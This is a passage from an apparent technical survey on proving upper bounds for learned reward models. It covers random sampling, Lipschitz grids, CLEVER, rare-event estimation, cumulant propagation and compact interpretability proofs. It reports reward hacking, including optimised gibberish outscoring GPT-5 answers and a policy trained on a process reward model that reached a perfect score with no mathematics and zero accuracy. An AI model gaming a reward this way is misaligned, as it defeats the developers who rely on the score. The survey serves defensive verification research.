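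The issue affected how the competition judged counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarged the region, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for claiming a proof.

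For a learned objective, the practical protection against rounding error is a margin between the certified upper bound and the threshold. If the threshold is 20 and the bound is 18, rounding would have to add 2 points to cause a false guarantee. Whether it can depends on the deployed program, and a full proof would need to bound the rounding error at every layer as well as the score.

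## Sampling, adversarial search and high-dimensional inputs

No current verifier can handle a reward model with billions of parameters, but such a model can score a response in a fraction of a second. A developer can therefore run it on many inputs and look at the highest scores. This works for any network, smooth or not, and doesn't require access to the weights.

### What a clean sample proves

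The earlier claim about 3,000 draws follows from a short calculation. Suppose that none of n independent draws scores above u, and let p be the probability that a fresh draw does. The chance that all n draws miss is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be below δ. So with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

For a million draws and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so at most 3 inputs in a million score above u. The bound does not depend on the network's size or the number of inputs. It also holds when u is the highest score in the sample, so we don't have to choose u in advance.

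Sampling does well on the two-unit example. The best of 1,000 random points in the square is typically within about 0.004 of the true maximum of 2.

Reducing the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion draws, though estimators designed for rare events sometimes need far fewer.

The guarantee remains useful under mild optimisation. If a system draws 16 responses from the same distribution and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that this score exceeds u is at most 16p, or 48 in a million. Training a policy, however, changes the distribution. If training makes no response more than K times as likely as before, the chance that a single response scores above u is at most K·p, but K can be very large. Making every token of a 1,000-token response 2% more likely makes the whole response 1.02^1000, or about 400 million, times as likely. K·p is then over 1,000, which is useless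 as a bound because a probability never exceeds 1.

### A spike that sampling misses

However large the sample, it gives no upper bound on the maximum. Take a reward with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and choose a centre c whose coordinates all lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Let m(x) be the largest of the differences |x_i − c_i|. Then the function

s(x) = 40 · max(0, 1 − 2·m(x))

equals 40 at the centre and 0 wherever any coordinate is at least 0.5 from the centre's. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, because two ReLUs give an absolute value, as before, and the larger of a and b is a + max(0, b − a).

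This spike covers half the range of every input, but a random point hits it only if all 100 inputs fall in the correct half. The probability of that is 2^−100, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion evaluations per second, the first hit would take around 40 trillion years on average. Gradient ascent from a random start would not help, since the slope is zero everywhere outside the spike.

Interval bounds, which use the weights, give the exact maximum in one pass. They show that m(x) is never negative, so s(x) is at most 40. The difficulty therefore comes from treating the network as a black box. But for a large trained network, bounds that use the weights are often very loose.

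### Certifying the maximum with a grid

A Lipschitz constant limits how sharp a spike can be, so a grid of evaluations combined with one does give an upper bound. Let L be the constant in the maximum norm, and let the region be the cube [−1, 1]^d. Cut each side into k equal parts and evaluate the function at the centre of every cell. No point is more than 1/k from the nearest centre, so the true maximum is at most L/k above the best score found. To get this error down to ε we need k = L/ε, which means

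(L/ε)^d evaluations.

In the two-unit example L = 2, so bounding the maximum to within ε = 0.2 takes 10² = 100 evaluations. The best cell centres have x1 = 0.9 and score 1.8, so the certificate is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, which happens to equal the true maximum. With 100 inputs and the same ratio of L to ε, the grid requires 10^100 evaluations. For the spike above, where L = 80, that grid would determine the maximum score only to within 8 points.

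Any other choice of points also requires at least (L/ε)^d evaluations in the worst case. With fewer, at least one cell of the grid has no evaluated point in its interior. The cell's half-width is ε/L, so a spike with slope L fits inside it and reaches a height of ε. If every evaluation returns 0, the function could be zero everywhere or could have this spike, so the evaluations don't prove that the maximum is below ε.

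Choosing each point based on earlier results doesn't help, since every result is 0 until a point lands in the spike. Random sampling helps little. With half as many points as cells, at least half the cells contain no point, so a spike in a randomly chosen cell is missed with probability at least one half.

### Which functions cost less to certify

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out how much cheaper the task gets for functions that are not the worst case. When the known L is a strict overestimate of the true constant, they prove that the number of evaluations needed is roughly proportional to

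∫ dx / ( max r − r(x) + ε )^d,

where the integral runs over the whole region. The factor of proportionality depends on L and d, and the upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor in ε. A point that scores far below the maximum contributes little, because one evaluation there rules out a large neighbourhood. On the square [−1, 1]², the integral has these values for two simple functions:

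| Function | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 400 | 40,000 |
| Single peak at the centre, falling by 1 per unit of distance | 12 | 29 |

The constant function is the worst case for certification. A single evaluation finds its maximum, but certifying that value requires evaluating the full grid, because any unchecked cell could contain a spike. A harmless reward with nothing to exploit can therefore take more evaluations to certify than one with a pronounced peak.

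Bachoc and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the optimal number of evaluations. It computes a Lipschitz bound for each cell and always splits the cell with the highest bound, much as a verifier does in branch and bound. In the two-unit example, it narrows the gap between the best score found and the upper bound to 0.0625 in at most 65 evaluations, whereas a grid needs 1,024. The algorithm still requires a valid L, and for difficult functions the number of evaluations grows exponentially with d.

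### Do neural networks escape?

Trained networks are a much smaller class than all Lipschitz functions, but Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* that restricting the problem to ReLU networks does not, in general, reduce the number of samples needed. In their setting, someone knows a network's architecture and a limit on its weights, and tries to reconstruct its function from its outputs at chosen points. The reconstruction must be accurate at every input.

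Their proof follows the argument for the grid. The main technical work is to show that networks with limited weights can still produce tall enough spikes, centred anywhere. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights no larger than 2, their formula gives about 10^160 samples to reconstruct every such network to within 1/1024. A stricter limit on the weights lowers this figure, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

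If just the average squared error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Reward models show a similar contrast, since they can be accurate on benchmarks but badly wrong at their extremes.

A network's worst error can far exceed its average error even when it has only one input. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function and measured an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, 68 times as high. They also trained networks to imitate randomly generated ones with one or three inputs. In the case they examined closely, the worst errors came from spikes in the network being imitated that fell between the sample points.

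The theorem shows that every sampling method fails on *some* network in the class, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether sampling fails as badly on typical trained networks. The theorem covers only ReLU networks and assumes that nobody can see the weights, whereas the developer of a reward model can.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

The simplest way to reduce the number of evaluations is to certify a smaller region. For a cube of half-width w, the grid needs (w·L/ε)^d points. With L/ε = 10 and d = 100, doubling the half-width from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the number of evaluations from one to 2^100, or about 10^30, which is infeasible.

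Some functions have many inputs but depend on only a few combinations of them. If a score depends on five combinations, each ranging from −1 to 1, a grid over those five needs 100,000 points at the same ratio. The image-generator benchmark in the verification competition has this form, since five numbers determine the whole image. In most trained networks, though, the other input directions still have a small effect. If one can prove that they never shift the score by more than η, adding η to the certified bound makes it valid. Checking this on samples alone is not enough, because the samples could miss a larger shift.

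Known structure can help even more. If a reward is a sum of 100 functions of one input each, and each function contributes an equal share of L, then ten evaluations per function are enough, which makes 1,000 in total instead of 10^100. Similarly, Berner and colleagues point out that m samples determine any one-variable polynomial of degree less than m. They add that such knowledge has to be built into the method, and that ordinary deep learning starts without it.

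### Text

The earlier count of 10^250 possible responses was for 50 tokens. With 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^510, so evaluating them all is even less feasible.

A limit on how much the score can change from one response to another would not help much. With a proof that replacing up to ten tokens never raises the score by more than an acceptable margin, one evaluation would cover every response that differs from the evaluated one in at most ten positions, around 10^64 responses. Covering the whole set would still take at least 10^446 evaluations. Longer responses would require even more, as would allowing the prompt to vary.

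### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples

A certificate from a grid needs a proven L, but the values that can be proven for large networks are often far too high to be useful. The largest gradient norm among many random points is easy to measure, but it may be too low for a valid certificate.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to extrapolate beyond the sampled gradients. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image can be altered before a classifier changes its answer. To compute it, they draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and calculate the gradient of the predicted class's lead over another class at each one. They keep the longest gradient and repeat the process 500 times.

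Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave. If the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families. The slopes of a Lipschitz function have a finite upper limit, and only the *reverse Weibull* family has a finite upper end, a:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a.

Here *G*(*y*) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most *y*. CLEVER fits *a*, *b* and *c* to the 500 maxima and treats *a* as the Lipschitz constant in the ball. It then divides the lead by *a* to get the score, which it caps at the ball's radius.

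The method needs half a million gradients per image and rival class, which was practical even for large ImageNet classifiers. The fitted distribution passed a standard statistical test for nearly every image. Yet some scores overstated the safe distance. On the Inception-v3 network, an attack changed the classifier's answer by moving the image less than that distance for up to 25% of images. On the other two ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues say the discrepancies on Inception-v3 were fairly small.

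A good fit to the sampled maxima gives little information about slopes the samples missed. On the 100-input spike, all 512,000 sampled gradients would almost certainly be zero, although the true constant is 80. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample with only one input.

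His example is a staircase with 255 steps between 0 and 1. From a distance it looks like the line y = x, but it is flat almost everywhere. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes it Lipschitz, as the theory requires. Suppose the ramps take up a billionth of the interval, so their slope is a billion. The chance that any of 512,000 random points lands on a ramp is about 0.05%. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER treats the function as constant even though it rises from 0 to 1.

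Putting such a staircase in front of an image classifier barely affects its answers, since the staircase only rounds the pixel values to 8 bits. Goodfellow points out that ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect on gradients. For instance, rounding can make a sigmoid unit's gradient exactly zero when the unit is close to its limit. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

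*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the score by arguing that CLEVER uses the classifier's raw outputs, which avoids saturation in a final sigmoid, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small area with misleading gradients. The paper accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as one that rounds the input, remain a concern. These two arguments are reasons to expect fewer bad estimates, but they don't make the score a proven bound.

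### Adaptive sampling of slopes

More recent work concentrates the samples where the function seems steepest. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) estimates general limits on how fast a function can change. The Lipschitz constant is the main example of such a limit. The algorithm divides the input region into boxes and samples more from those where it has already found a large gradient, with a bonus for boxes where the gradients vary a lot or where it has taken few samples. From time to time it cuts the most promising box in half.

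Each gradient is a slope that the function really has, so the result is a lower bound on L, except that software can report a false slope at a kink. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − x is zero everywhere, but standard software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so it reports a slope of −1 at x = 0. This rarely matters because random points almost never land exactly on a kink. Nazarov and colleagues also show that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. They don't say how many samples would be enough to claim an upper bound, and the spike argument rules out any useful number for general networks with many inputs.

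On networks with 64 units per layer, their method handled 11 hidden layers within a minute, compared with nine for LipSDP and three for an exact mixed-integer method. Where exact values were available, the sampled estimates followed them closely. For one larger network, the LipSDP bound was at least 356% higher than the sampled estimate. Nazarov and colleagues conclude that LipSDP is very loose, which seems likely, but too low a sampled estimate would produce the same gap. A certificate has to use the LipSDP value until someone narrows the gap.

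### Measured extremes of reward models

The scores that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2026 show how little random inputs reveal about the worst case. Besides the GPT-5 answers and the optimised gibberish already described, they scored random strings of tokens, and they repeated the comparison on a second model. The average scores were:

| Reward model | Random strings | GPT-5 answers | Optimised gibberish |
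|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, Llama version | −3.42 | +17.48 | +43.78 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, Qwen version | −7.94 | +8.12 | +16.86 |

The Llama version, which is the Skywork model from the earlier sections, ranked first on RewardBench 2. None of its 800 random strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, so by the formula for clean samples, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of random strings would. But all 800 optimised strings scored higher than the GPT-5 answers. Someone who had looked only at the random strings could reasonably have concluded that the model gives gibberish low scores. A sample of this size shows almost nothing about the far upper tail of the scores, whose shape also affects what a policy gains by optimising them.

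In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer, with 1 as a perfect score. They searched for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems, then measured the volume of the high-scoring region around each optimised input.

| Model | Score before search | Score after search | Volume around optimised input | Volume around random input |
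|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 0.42 |

On the smallest model, the high-scoring region was 2.2 times as large around the optimised input as around a random one. Small changes to the input therefore leave the score high, which makes the error easier to exploit. These measurements average over only eight problems and cover only the directions in which Tiwari and colleagues moved the inputs. Random sampling could still miss the region, because a region can be wide in every direction and yet fill very little of the input space. The 100-input spike, for example, is wide in every direction but fills only 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the cube.

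The search had little success on the larger Skywork model and none on the Qwen model, where the scores of flawed solutions fell. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model resists the search because it scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. They then trained a policy with the same model as its reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy was getting the maximum score of 1.0 with responses that contained no mathematics, and its accuracy had fallen to zero.

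The two experiments covered different inputs, since the search only added to existing solutions while the policy could write anything. Even so, a developer who had taken the failed search as evidence of a safe maximum would have been wrong by the full distance from the highest score the search found to the top of the scale.

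## Rare extreme outputs and proofs from a network's internal structure

A million draws with no extreme score show only that the probability of one is at most 3 in a million. That bound is useless for a policy whose training could make a response 400 million times as likely. If the developer knew that the probability was at most one in a trillion, the same policy would produce an extreme score on at most 0.04% of its responses. Plain sampling would need 3 trillion draws with no extreme score to establish this.

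*Low-probability estimation* aims to obtain such figures at an affordable cost. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the task by an input distribution D, a model M and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] for x drawn from D.

For a reward model, C could be "the score exceeds 20". With n draws, plain sampling can't distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n, because C almost never occurs in the sample, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tried two kinds of method that might do better.

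### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws from another distribution q, under which the event is common, and then reweights the draws:

Pr = average over draws from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, 0 if not ],

where p(x) is the probability of x under D.

The 100-input spike from the previous section shows how much this can help. Someone who knows the spike's centre can draw only from the box within 0.5 of that point. Every draw then scores above zero and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a single draw gives the exact probability of a score above zero. Someone who doesn't know the centre has to find the spike first, and a search that finds only half of the box gives half the true probability, with no sign that anything is missing.

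Wu and Hilton use gradients to guide the search. In their experiments, the rare event is that a transformer gives its highest output, or *logit*, to a particular next token t. One method, ITGIS, samples input tokens independently but makes a token more likely at positions where, by a gradient estimate, it raises t's logit on average. This misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when t's logit is high only if the last two input tokens match. The other method, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t is t's logit and T sets how strongly the walk favours high logits.

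### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the event's probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as 256 random bits gives a good estimate of the probability of that hash, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

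Activation extrapolation uses the same idea. It fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event.

Wu and Hilton's main version is *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD). It records the activations just before the last layer for n inputs and rescales them to make them uncorrelated. It then splits each activation vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. Combining every a with every b gives n² synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the model output t.

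Suppose the model outputs t only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large for one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the true probability of t is one in 100 million. Among 65,536 samples, six or seven will have a large a and about as many will have a large b, but probably none will have both. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 will have both large, so the estimate is right. But if something in the network prevents a and b from being large together, the true probability is zero and the estimate is still one in 100 million. This can happen even when a and b are uncorrelated, because uncorrelated variables are not necessarily independent.

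A simpler baseline, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between t's logit and the highest logit.

QLD would gain nothing on a reward model whose last layer is a single linear map, because the score depends on the activations along only one direction. Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that triggers the event, which here is that same direction. The part a alone then determines the score, so the estimate is just the fraction of samples above the threshold. A direction at 45 degrees to it would divide the score evenly between a and b, and could restore the advantage if the two parts are close to independent.

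### The 2024 results

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, each 512 units wide. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words, and drew the tokens independently in each. They estimated reference probabilities from 4.3 billion samples per distribution and model, then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls.

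They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when q = p. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.40 and one ten times too low costs 6.70. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
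| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, which almost never produces these events within the budget. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear. With many more samples, QLD improved but levelled off at a higher loss than the importance-sampling methods, so its independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

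Even the lowest average loss, 1.37, is about what an estimate ten times too high would get. The models are also tiny, and the event is a single token, which a developer could filter out. Angell and colleagues, in the tail-risk work mentioned earlier, used importance sampling on full responses to a fixed prompt. They altered the model's activations to make harmful responses common, then reweighted the responses. This setup is closer to that of a policy and its reward.

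### Multilevel splitting

Another way to reach a rare event is to break it into stages that are each fairly common. For score levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with L_K the threshold of interest,

Pr(score ≥ L_K) = Pr(score ≥ L₁) · Pr(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_{K−1}).

Suppose that one response in a million scores at least 20. Choose six levels, ending at 20, so that a tenth of the responses pass the first level and a tenth of those that pass any level also pass the next. Then:

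1. Draw 1,000 random responses and count how many reach the first level, say 104.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy by a random walk that rejects any step below the current level. Ideally, this gives 1,000 fresh draws from the responses above that level.
4. Count how many reach the next level, and repeat.

If the six counts are 104, 97, 92, 108, 101 and 95, the estimate is

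0.104 × 0.097 × 0.092 × 0.108 × 0.101 × 0.095 ≈ 0.96 in a million.

This takes 6,000 draws. If the draws are independent, each stage has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the six stages combined have a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million draws for the same precision. The random walk adds evaluations, but even with 20 steps per copy the total is only about 100,000.

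*Adaptive* multilevel splitting picks the levels from the observed scores, so nobody has to know them in advance.

A walk that is too short can bias the result, because the copies stay close to a few survivors and don't represent everything above the level. Small errors also multiply across stages. If each stage's fraction comes out at 0.08 instead of 0.1, the final estimate is almost four times too low.

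Splitting has a more serious problem when climbing from moderate scores doesn't lead to high ones. A reward might have a broad hill that peaks at 18 and, elsewhere, a narrow spike that rises to 40 from responses scoring 2. The population climbs the hill, no member reaches 20, and the estimate is zero. Ideal splitting is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct. But here that average depends on very rare runs that happen to start on the spike, so a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get zero.

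### How the 2026 work changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply adaptive splitting to the activations just before the last layer. They fit a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then move through activation space towards vectors that make the model output t. This avoids searching through text, and each step needs only the final part of the network.

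The estimate now depends on the tail of the fitted distribution. A value six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of one in a billion under a Gaussian, but about one in 3,500 under a Student-t with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning runs, a Gaussian fit typically had five times the loss of a Student-t fit. They traced their worst underestimates to a mismatch in the tail. They also note that the sampler may reach activations that no text produces.

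They also changed the scoring. The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns. Wu and Hilton had therefore fitted a correction curve to each method's outputs, using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their alternative is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where, in their notation, q is the true probability and p the estimate. This is a *proper* scoring rule: someone who is unsure of the probability minimises their expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets the relative cost of underestimates. They also reweight the losses so that a tenfold error costs about the same at every probability. With α = 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction cost about 3. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss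 is the Itakura–Saito loss again.

On the same benchmark, with α = 1.5 and no correction curve, the splitting method had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more.

The 2024 conclusion that importance sampling beats activation-based methods therefore depends on the correction curve and on how heavily the two kinds of error are penalised relative to each other. The penalty for an estimate of zero also matters, although Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings held when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude. At a true probability of one in 10 million and the value of ε used with α = 1.5, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 330, over a hundred times that for a tenfold error.

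The rarest cases are hard to judge under any loss. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in the 4.3 billion reference samples, so the estimate used as its true probability has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say that the method does not certify safety.

### Computing an average from the weights

The methods so far all run the network on samples. The Alignment Research Center is also developing *mechanistic estimation*, which calculates the average output from the weights and a formula for the input distribution.

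The average reward in the two-unit example can be calculated by hand. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard Gaussians instead of points in the square. Each unit's input is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of max(0, z) is σ/√(2π), which here is about 0.564. The average reward is therefore exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128. An estimate from ten thousand samples would have a standard error of about 0.012.

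In a deeper network, the inputs to later units are sums of ReLU outputs, which are no longer exactly Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that tracks how far they deviate from a Gaussian, using *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a set of activations are their means, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm computes all cumulants up to some order K at each layer from those at the previous layer. This computation is exact for linear layers, but activation functions have to be approximated by polynomials.

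The May 2026 result concerns *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which are plain feedforward networks, with random Gaussian weights. For polynomial activations and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove the following as the width n grows:

| Method | Time for a mean squared error of order ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | proportional to n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant algorithm | proportional to n²/ε² |
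| Faster version, for ε² of order 1/n² or smaller | proportional to n/ε² |

The faster version stores the high-order cumulants in a compressed form. It beats sampling by a factor of n, up to constants that depend on depth. The guarantee holds only on average over random draws of the weights, so errors on particular networks can be large.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on overheads that add little to that number.

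Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an output exceeds a threshold. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. A run of 5,695 samples would miss such an event about 99% of the time. The algorithm outperformed every baseline for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

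The main caveat is that a reward model's weights are not random, because training selects them to produce particular behaviour. Wu and colleagues say their methods have good guarantees only for random networks. Perhaps for this reason, when they used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and think finding the structure will probably require a record of how training went. The methods also need a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for human prompts.

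### Compact proofs

A *compact proof* uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a bound on its performance with less computation than testing every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has only a single-head attention layer between its input and output layers. The main experiment covered 151 of these networks, trained from different random starting points, and 102 proof strategies.

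The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. When the input is 63, 62, 62, 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention and each 62 gets about 16%, so the output is still 63.

The network has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

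Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations based on the explanation. For instance, attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to, and hardly at all on the last number in the input. Gross and colleagues set whatever the approximation leaves out to the value that lowers accuracy most, so the bound remains valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation does make the bound looser.

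| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic in vocabulary size | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than testing every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 points.

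The averaging step prevents a proof from combining worst cases that can't occur together. For example, suppose we want the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising each term separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because the first term uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. The second term's average for each y is −10y. If we move that average into the first term before minimising, the terms become 0 and z, and the bound becomes −1.

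The same problem limits larger proofs. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several multiplied matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the bound useless. Interval bounds and products of layer norms loosen with depth for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network do not accumulate. If so, better interpretability would not remove the difficulty.

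### Attempts to extend the proofs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. They cite two published explanations of the same network that contradict each other. Turning both into proofs would allow researchers to compare them by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. The method also works for quantities that should stay low, such as a loss, where it gives an upper bound. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. (Related work continues: *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, with provable guarantees.)

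For larger language models, researchers often explain a simpler stand-in for part of a layer instead of the layer itself. A *sparse autoencoder* reproduces the layer's activations using units, only a few of which are active at a time, and a *transcoder* does the same for the output of the layer's feedforward part. A compact proof based on a stand-in would have to allow for the largest possible difference between the stand-in and the original.

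*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verifiers to bound this difference. For an autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical bound is less than 1 in any coordinate, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the activations themselves. Both the bounds and the differences found by attacks grow in later layers, so loose verification is not the only reason the bounds grow. Training the layer-6 autoencoder to be easier to verify cut its bound by about 90%.

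These bounds do not yet combine into a bound for the whole model. At each layer, they cover only the region spanned by activations from a set of paraphrases, and the earlier layers could produce activations outside that region.

### From probabilities and averages to a maximum

Importance sampling gives a statistical estimate, which is reliable if the samples cover all the ways the event can happen. QLD and cumulant propagation on a trained network give heuristic estimates with no known error bound. A compact proof gives a true statement about average performance. Even with an exact probability or average, we may know little about the maximum. For the 100-input spike, the probability of a score above zero and the average score are both below 10⁻³⁰, but the maximum is 40.

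A Lipschitz constant L can turn a bound on the probability of high scores into a bound on the maximum score. If some input scored above u + ε, every input within ε/L of it would score above u. On the cube [−1, 1]^d, with L in the maximum norm, those inputs fill at least a fraction (ε/2L)^d of the volume. So if the probability that a random input scores above u is provably smaller than this fraction, the maximum is at most u + ε. With L/ε = 10, the probability has to be below 1/400 in two dimensions and below 10⁻¹³⁰ in a hundred. An estimate of the probability can't replace the proof, because with even a tiny error, it could miss a small region where scores exceed u + ε.

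Compact proofs come closer to a worst-case guarantee than you would guess from their accuracy figures. The cubic proof shows that the network is right on particular inputs and then counts them, so it certifies each input it covers. It covers 95.3% of the 17 million inputs, which leaves about 790,000 uncertified. The network is right on most of those too, but a single input on which it is wrong is enough for an optimiser to exploit.

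## Training or altering an objective so that it can be bounded

The methods described so far start from a trained network and try to prove something about it. A developer who controls the training can also build an objective that is easy to bound, or alter a finished one to make it easier to bound.

The easiest way to certify a bound is to pass the output through a sigmoid, the function σ in the Bradley–Terry loss. Every score then lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights and the input. As with clipping, the bound is valid, but it doesn't show which inputs score close to the maximum. On the Skywork reward model, the average score for GPT-5 answers becomes 0.99999997, and the average for gibberish is even closer to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both round to exactly 1.

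A bound on the scores of a set of inputs is *informative* only if it is lower than some score that matters, such as the score of an ordinary good answer. Good answers average 17.48, so a proof that no gibberish string scores above 15 would be informative.

A Lipschitz constant can be uninformative in the same way. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both the constant L and the lead m of a good response over a bad one by 1,000, so the certified radius m/L stays the same. Training can instead improve the ratio of the leads to the constant.

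### Critics with a limited slope

Work on limiting slopes during training owes much to GAN critics, which are learned losses. In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic f looks for

the largest value of [ average f on real images − average f on generated images ],

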